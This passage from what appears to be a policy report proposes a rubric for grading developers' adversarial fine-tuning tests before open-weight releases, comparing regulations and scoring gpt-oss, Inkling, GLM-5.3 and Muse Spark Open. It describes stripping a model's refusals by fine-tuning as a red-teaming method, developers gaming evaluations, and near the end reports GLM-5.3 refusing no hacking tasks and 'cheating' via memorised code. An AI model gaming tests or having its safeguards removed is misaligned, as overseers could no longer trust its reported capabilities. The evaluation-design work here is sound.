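"State of the art" also depends on what developers publish. OpenAI's study gave regulators a public example of a serious attack on an open model, against which they could reasonably measure later signatories. If other developers attack their models in private, or not at all, OpenAI's August 2025 study will remain the public standard. The phrase leaves open how much computing power, how many runs and which kinds of data a developer needs.

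A related provision requires evaluations to be reproducible and to have internal and external validity, meaning that the test measures what it should and its results hold outside the test. For a fine-tuning attack, reproducibility would at least mean repeating the training with different random seeds, since a single run can fail by chance. Whoever runs the test would not need to publish the recipe, because a regulator or a trusted evaluator could repeat the attack in private.

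### State laws and Chinese rules

The Future of Life Institute groups together similar provisions in California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. They require a large developer to publish a transparency report when it deploys a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report summarises the developer's catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the extent to which outsiders took part.

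These disclosure rules are useful, but they cover only the assessments that the developer's own framework calls for. If the framework doesn't mention fine-tuning, the developer has no fine-tuning results to summarise. The duty to report on substantially modified models could apply to a company that retrains someone else's open model, but only if that company counts as a large frontier developer. The biology start-up in METR's example probably wouldn't qualify. Illinois also requires independent audits, which could reveal that a developer skipped a test it had promised.

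Chinese rules matter because many of the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. The institute finds no binding national rule or standard in China that explicitly covers frontier AI risks or specifies how to assess them. Shenzhen requires advance assessments of high-risk applications, but its rule doesn't apply to the models of Z.ai, DeepSeek or Alibaba, which are based elsewhere. A draft Shanghai standard lists help with biological and chemical weapons as a dangerous capability of large models, but its testing provision covers only cyberattacks.

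Tse and colleagues describe further guidance from TC260, China's cybersecurity standards committee. Under this guidance, model providers and open-source communities should agree on shared rules, warn users about risks and specify prohibited uses. Licence restrictions may deter companies, but they don't show what the model could do for someone who ignores them.

### The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

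Of these sources, Tse and colleagues expect the most before an open release. They want developers to assess what a well-resourced group could extract from the weights by fine-tuning, and to give auditors full access to the weights and internal states. Besides fine-tuning, their list of tampering methods includes pruning, merging, editing and compressing models.

The results help place the model in one of three zones. In the green zone, the developer may publish the weights if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the original model and maliciously fine-tuned versions. In the yellow zone, it should release in stages or restrict access. In the red zone, it should suspend the release. A developer can hardly show that a model belongs in the green zone without running such a test, so the test directly affects the release decision, a role that no indicator in the AI Safety Index gives it.

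Tse and colleagues also want developers to repeat the affected tests after a material change in training, tools or release method. This would have applied to Muse Spark Open, since Meta's April assessment covered an earlier, hosted version. It might also have applied to gpt-oss-safeguard, for which OpenAI relied on its earlier study. OpenAI could have followed this recommendation with a short test of what its extra training had changed.

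One weakness of the framework is that the effort expected of a developer depends partly on how its model compares with the best closed models. Models that exceed the closed frontier need the most intensive evaluation and an outside audit, while those well below it need only "simplified evaluation". An open model that matched GPT-5.3-Codex today might count as well below the frontier and qualify for simplified evaluation, although OpenAI treated that model as High in cybersecurity.

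Tse and colleagues also write that simulated tampering gives "tighter upper bounds" on a model's worst behaviour. This overstates what the test shows, because a better-funded or cleverer attacker may still elicit worse behaviour. A developer that treats its own attack as an upper bound has no reason to leave a safety margin above the result.

The thresholds are also a matter of judgement. Tse and colleagues want developers to weigh a model's capability together with its deployment environment, its likely attackers and society's ability to withstand harm. The same model could then be acceptable in a country with good biosecurity and unacceptable in one without it. Since a published model is available in both, a developer would have to judge it by the less prepared country, though this isn't explicit in the framework.

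It isn't clear how far the framework binds Z.AI. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave the company a D- overall and recorded that it had published no safety framework. The document with Concordia AI partly fills that gap, but it makes recommendations to developers in general and does not commit Z.AI to particular decisions. Tse and colleagues present the release of GLM-5.3 as an example of good practice because vetted security partners tested the model first and Z.AI released the weights only after safety evaluations. They don't say whether anyone fine-tuned the model for harm during that period.

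The UK AI Security Institute's guidance supports the same general approach, including worst-case testing. Tse and colleagues cite it on staged release, documentation and checks by the platforms that host models. A developer can ignore such guidance without breaking a commitment, so it helps a rater more in justifying the criterion than in scoring it.

### The requirements compared

The table covers the four kinds of evidence a rater needs. The row for the European code covers only its provisions on evaluation and elicitation.

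| Document | Attacker budget | Effort to draw out capability | Outside review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | None named | Credit for describing state-of-the-art methods, with fine-tuning as one example | Two indicators, plus questions about evaluators' ties | Credit for a clear account of elicitation |
| SaferAI's four headings | None named | None named | Independent oversight of the company's framework | Risk management and incidents, not test scores |
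| EU Code of Practice | Must match likely misusers, no figure | At least state of the art, no minimum | Outside these provisions | Outside these provisions |
| California, New York and Illinois laws | None named | Whatever the developer's framework says | Developer must report how far outsiders took part | Summary of assessments and results |
| Concordia AI and Z.AI framework | A well-resourced group, no figure | Many kinds of tampering, no minimum for any | Full access for auditors | Model cards and evaluation data encouraged, no required fine-tuning results |

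The budget column has the fewest entries. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework describes a well-resourced attacker but gives no figure. One developer could therefore spend millions of dollars on the test while another runs a short job on a large cluster, and both could claim to have represented that attacker.

The framework also sets no minimum for effort, such as a number of runs, a search over settings or a learning curve, and doesn't require the developer to publish the score after the attack. This leaves room for Thinking Machines to argue that its compliance-only test of Inkling was a worst-case evaluation under adversarial fine-tuning. The stronger argument is that a well-resourced group would also train the model for skill, but a reader would have to piece it together from the framework's separate passages on capability and attackers.

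## How could a rubric turn this evidence into a score?

No existing rating gives a separate mark for an adversarial fine-tuning test, so a rater who wants one has to design the scale. The scale below, an illustration created for this reference, marks a release from 0 to 3 on each of the four kinds of evidence. Each level describes something a rater can look up in a document, so two raters with the same documents should usually agree.

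| Evidence | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker budget | Developer describes no attacker | Developer describes the attacker's resources but not its own spending | Developer reports the assumed budget and its own spending | Level 2, plus scores at several budgets, up to at least a professional team's |
| Effort | No fine-tuning for harm | Anti-refusal training only | Anti-refusal and domain capability training, with tools, in biology and cybersecurity | Level 2, plus learning curves, the number of runs and a positive control |
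| Outside review | No outside involvement | Outsiders tested the model but did not review the attack | Outsiders reviewed the attack, and at least one published its own account | Level 2, plus an outside team's own fine-tuning attack before release |
| Publication | Nothing about a test after fine-tuning | A conclusion without scores | Scores before and after the attack | Level 2, plus compute, confidence intervals and thresholds that the developer registered in advance |

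Nothing in the table depends on how dangerous the model turned out to be.

If a rubric uses fixed descriptions, developers can aim for the minimum that each level's wording requires. The AI Safety Index avoids this by leaving the weights to its experts, and the Future of Life Institute keeps their individual grades confidential. This makes the index harder to game, but a company can't work out which gap lowered its grade most.

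### Marks for four releases

GLM-5.3 is the example here of a release with no published test. Inkling is a useful fourth case because Thinking Machines reported a test but published no scores.

| Release | Budget | Effort | Outside review | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 1: OpenAI assumed seven figures but did not report its spending | 2: both kinds of training in both domains, but one learning curve and no positive control | 2: METR reviewed the method and published its own account, but no outside team fine-tuned the model | 2: scores at every stage, but no compute figure or thresholds |
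| Inkling | 0: no attacker budget found | 1: anti-refusal training only | 1: four outside testers, with no sign that they reviewed the attack | 1: a conclusion without scores |
| GLM-5.3 | 0: no test found | 0: no test found | 1: security partners tested the model before release | 0: no test found |
| Muse Spark Open | 0: no test found | 0: no test found | 0: no outside testing found | 0: no test found |

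The zeros for Muse Spark Open are provisional, since the model card or the full report that Meta has promised could raise every mark. The single point for GLM-5.3 relies on Tse and colleagues' account of its staged release, and three of that group work for Z.AI.

The most debatable mark is probably gpt-oss's 1 for budget. OpenAI described its attacker in more detail than anyone else has, so a lenient rater might give gpt-oss a 2 even though OpenAI gave no spending figure.

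### Three ways to combine the marks

A rater could average the four marks, or take the lowest, on the reasoning that a test is only as good as its weakest part. The rubric here instead uses a gate. A release gets 0 unless its publication mark is at least 2, meaning the developer has published scores measured after the attack. A release that passes gets the average of its four marks.

The last row below describes a hypothetical developer that ran an excellent test, showed a rater everything in confidence, and published only a one-sentence conclusion. It receives marks of 3, 3, 3 and 1.

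| Release | Average | Lowest mark | Gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 1.75 | 1 | 1.75 |
| Inkling | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hypothetical private test | 2.50 | 1 | 0 |

gpt-oss leads the real releases under every method, though the gap between it and Inkling grows from 1 point to 1.75 under the gate. The order changes once the private test is included. It beats gpt-oss on the average, ties with it on the lowest mark and drops to the bottom under the gate.

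Averaging the marks gives developers credit for partial progress, which suits a field where most have done nothing and any step is worth encouraging. But a developer that keeps its test secret can still score well if its other marks are strong, and the public then has to trust the rater's account of a test that nobody else can examine.

Using the lowest mark as the score also has a problem, because it can hide large differences. If Thinking Machines added one paragraph describing its assumed attacker, Inkling's marks would all be 1 and it would tie with gpt-oss, although OpenAI's attack was much more thorough. The same would happen with a real scorecard. In the December 2025 edition of the AI Safety Index, overall scores ran from 2.67 for Anthropic down to 0.98 for Alibaba Cloud. If companies had been ranked by their lowest domain grade, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would all have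 had a D and the other five an F. That would have drawn attention to the industry's weakest area, which the averages obscure, but readers would have learned almost nothing about how the companies differ.

The gate seems the best of the three for this criterion. It makes publishing scores a developer's most valuable next step, and that takes little work once the test exists. Inkling would go from 0 to 1 if Thinking Machines released the numbers it presumably already has. Meta could also reach 1 by removing Muse Spark Open's refusals, publishing the scores before and after, and describing the attacker it had in mind.

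The drawback of the gate is that one rater could cut gpt-oss from 1.75 to 0 by deciding that OpenAI's publication deserved a 1. The condition therefore has to be a plain fact, such as whether a table of post-attack scores exists, and not a judgment of the table's quality. Developers can still give sensitive details to an independent body in confidence, as the STREAM reporting standard allows, as long as the scores are public.

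### Why a reassuring result should earn nothing

Adding a mark when a model stays weak after an attack would reward developers for attacking badly, even though staying weak is a better result than becoming dangerous.

Suppose a developer's policy treats 50% on some biology benchmark as the danger level. A serious attack on its new model would reach 57%, and a cheap one would reach 44%. The serious attack earns 2 points for each of the four kinds of evidence, while the cheap one earns 1 for budget and effort and 2 for the others. If the rubric also gave 3 points for a result below the danger level and 0 for a result above it, the cheap attack would get the higher total.

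| Attack | Average of four marks | Average with a mark for the result |
|---|---|---|
| Serious | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Cheap | 1.5 | 1.8 |

With the fifth mark, the developer saves money, improves its rating and gets to release the model, all without cheating.

Leaving out the fifth mark keeps the scorecard from adding to the pressure, but the pressure remains because a low score still helps to justify a release.

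Fortune (2026) reports that Meta admitted raising Llama 4's benchmark scores by using unreleased versions fine-tuned for particular tasks, while the public version did worse. In a danger test, a developer could make its model look less dangerous by attacking an early or weakened copy.

Open weights make this fairly easy to catch. A developer can publish a digital fingerprint (a short code computed from a file) of the weights it attacked, and anyone can check it against the fingerprint of the released file. If a developer attacked a near-final copy, as OpenAI did, the fingerprints would not match, and the developer would need to publish a comparison of the two copies instead.

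A developer could also inflate its spending with badly configured runs, or choose a reviewer it expects to be friendly. The effort marks partly guard against wasted spending because they depend on learning curves and a positive control. Raters can ask about a reviewer's financial ties, as the Future of Life Institute now does. Neither defence would stop a developer determined to cheat, and raters should revise the scale from time to time as developers learn to tailor their reports to it.

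### When the test finds danger

If a rubric scores the testing but not the results, a developer could find that its model is dangerous, publish the weights anyway and still get full marks. Lowering the mark would be worse because it would discourage other developers from testing. The decision to release belongs in a separate criterion, which a scorecard could use to cap the developer's overall rating.

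The cap has to cover untested models too. Otherwise a developer with a dangerous model could avoid the cap by not testing it. If a scorecard applied the same cap to every capable open model without a published test, a developer would lose nothing by testing and might gain a good deal.

A delay is harder to judge from outside because companies postpone releases for many reasons. A rater could check what the developer did with the time. If the developer filtered data or retrained the model and then repeated the attack, the new scores should earn credit as usual, but a delay with no new test should earn no extra marks.

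Withholding is the hardest outcome to score, because a scorecard that rates only published models excludes it. A developer could run an excellent test, find a serious problem, keep the weights private and get no credit. Raters could accept results for withheld models, but an outside body would need to confirm them, since a developer could falsely claim to have withheld a dangerous model.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* (2026) is a partial precedent because it disclosed an alarming result about a model whose weights Meta keeps, though it did not cover a fine-tuning test. By contrast, TechCentral.ie reports that Meta has released no performance data for Muse Wonder, its newer closed model. Keeping Muse Wonder private may well be prudent, but a rater has no result to credit.

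Sometimes a model's dangers become clear only after release. Tse and colleagues accept that developers and others must then shift to measures across the wider ecosystem. A developer that reruns its attack a year later and publishes a worse result helps defenders, so a rater should raise its marks for the better test and leave the earlier marks unchanged.

### Small models, derivatives and missing reports

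A full attack on a small, weak model would waste money, but it is hard for a rater to know that a model is weak. Company size and parameter count are both poor guides, because a large company can publish a tiny model and a small model can inherit skills from a larger one, as Muse Glimmer may have done from Muse Spark.

A capability trigger works better. The developer removes the model's refusals, gives it a browser and a terminal, and runs the dangerous-capability benchmarks. The model needs the full attack only if it scores within some margin of a fixed danger level. If the danger level is 60% and the margin is 20 points, a model that scores 35% is exempt and one that scores 45% is not.

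The margin should be larger than the biggest gain domain capability training is likely to produce. That gain is hard to estimate now because gpt-oss is the only release with published scores for both stages. Each further test would improve the estimate.

The danger level also has to stay fixed. If it rose with the best closed models, more releases would qualify for the exemption every time those models improved. A scorecard should list the release as exempt, with the scores that justify it, because giving it a 3 would credit the developer for a test it didn't run.

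Other proposals and rules also take a graduated approach. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight policy, proposes tiers of openness based on demonstrated safety and the context of the release. According to TechCentral.ie, the EU AI Act exempts truly open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk.

A model fine-tuned from an already tested one could receive the same scores if the new training data contained nothing from a dangerous domain and a short rerun of the benchmarks, with refusals removed, showed no gain. gpt-oss-safeguard appears to meet the first condition, and OpenAI could check the second with little effort. Tse and colleagues point out that even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. That matters for everyday safety but wouldn't change the result of a test that removes refusals first.

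A model cannot inherit a score from a parent that nobody has tested. This applies to Muse Glimmer, because Meta's April assessment of its parent, Muse Spark, did not involve training the model for dangerous skills. A company that retrains an open model on its own laboratory data should also test the new model afresh, whatever the parent's score.

Sometimes a developer mentions tests but doesn't publish them. The institute acknowledges the general problem that companies control what they disclose, so a grader struggles to tell poor transparency from poor practice. The gate scores both as 0. This is unfair to a developer that did good work in private, but the developer can correct the score at any time by publishing the tests, and readers can't rely on evidence they can't see.

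A rubric needs a cutoff date for reports that developers have promised but not yet published. A rater could score each release on the day the weights come out and again 90 days later, and show both scores. The first score would reflect the evidence the public had when the developer released the weights, which can't be undone. A late report should raise the second score because it is still useful to defenders.

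### Fairness to open and small developers

In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave Mistral, a French developer of open-weight models, a failing overall grade in its index. Mistral objected that the index penalises open-source work. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argues that businesses using its models can build in the safety controls their situation requires. It adds, "Open, independently scrutinized models are the check on that concentration of power."

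The argument about business customers is correct but limited. A bank that downloads a model has good reason to add controls, but the test concerns people who download it to do harm, and they have no reason to add any. The point about scrutiny supports publishing a test, since outsiders can check an open developer's claims in ways they can't check a closed developer's.

Mistral has a better case if a scorecard also applies this criterion to closed models. A closed model with no fine-tuning service would score either 0 for skipping an irrelevant test or 3 for keeping its weights private, and both scores would be wrong. The criterion should apply only to models that outsiders can fine-tune, and a rater should compare those models with one another.

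Openness may not explain the failing grades. Axios reports that four of the nine companies (Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) did not answer the institute's survey. Three of those four received failing overall grades, and none of the companies that answered did. Not answering may have lowered Mistral's marks, although companies with weak safety practices may also be the least inclined to answer.

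Cost is a more serious objection, because few small developers can spend seven figures on attacking their own model. The Future of Life Institute grades companies of every size against the same absolute standards. That seems right for this criterion, because a model's danger doesn't depend on the size of its developer. But most small developers wouldn't need to spend that much, because they would stop at the capability trigger, which requires little more than anti-refusal training and a set of benchmarks.

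For developers that go further, $100,000 would be less than 2% of the cost of renting the computing time for gpt-oss-120b's training run at October 2026 prices. A developer that can train a model close to the danger level can probably afford that. Mistral has just released Large 4, which has a trillion parameters.

*The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) calls for research into how much information a test must provide for regulators to justify requiring it, and whether a lighter test would be equally effective. To support this research, it recommends that researchers document both the effectiveness and the burden of their evaluations. Scores at several budgets provide this record. If an attack at $30,000 and one at $1 million reach nearly the same score across many models, raters could stop asking for the more expensive one.

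Shared testing could lower the cost further. Casper and colleagues note that the computing cost of fine-tuning makes tampering tests especially hard to run across thousands of open models, and they call for infrastructure that balances efficiency with thoroughness. A shared facility with experienced staff could run one standard attack for any small developer. However, developers might learn to make models that resist that attack and little else. Changing the attack regularly and keeping part of it private would help prevent this.

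Outside testers don't need to wait for developers. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models, runs its own benchmarks on new releases, and its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports in November 2026. The company keeps its questions private so that they stay out of training data, and it publishes every result so that bad ones can't be hidden. Its chemical and biological benchmarks measure how well safeguards resist jailbreak prompts, so they don't replace a fine-tuning attack. Still, a tester could apply the same rules to fine-tuned versions of open models and withhold the sensitive details. A developer that skipped the test would then face somebody else's result, which might be a stronger incentive to run it than a score of 0.

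### Showing the finding next to the mark

A high mark means that the developer tested thoroughly, but many readers will take it to mean that the model is safe, even if a footnote explains the difference. Two releases could both score 2.5 when one is far below its danger level after the attack and the other is just above it. A scorecard that prints only the 2.5 leaves out this difference, which is the most important fact in the evidence.

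So the finding should appear in words beside the mark. This could bring back the reward for weak attacks, since a developer would like to see "below the danger level" in print. A rater can avoid most of this risk by printing any alarming finding, but printing a reassuring one only when the effort mark is at least 2, and otherwise writing "inconclusive". An alarming result counts even if the attack was crude, but a reassuring result from a crude attack means very little.

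| Release | Score with the gate | Finding | Date of finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss | 1.75 | Below High in biology and cybersecurity after the attack, by OpenAI's judgement; narrow margin in biology | August 2025 |
| Inkling | 0 | Inconclusive | July 2026 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0 | Completed 3 of 13 multi-stage hacking scenarios without harmful fine-tuning | October 2026 |
| Muse Spark Open | 0 | No result after an attack found | October 2026 |

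GLM-5.3's entry comes from Irregular, a company that tests AI systems for security risks. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that Irregular ran the model through simulated attacks based on real incidents. The model refused none of the tasks and completed three scenarios at least once each, the strongest result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Irregular tested the model after release, so the result doesn't raise Z.AI's marks, but a reader deciding how worried to be about GLM-5.3 would learn far more from it than from the 0.

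Alarming findings need checking as well. In separate tests of whether GLM-5.3 could find flaws planted in open-source code, Irregular found that memorised code contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs it examined. Those successes may overstate the model's skill at finding unfamiliar flaws. A rater should check how the model got its answers before publishing a score, and give the developer a chance to reply.
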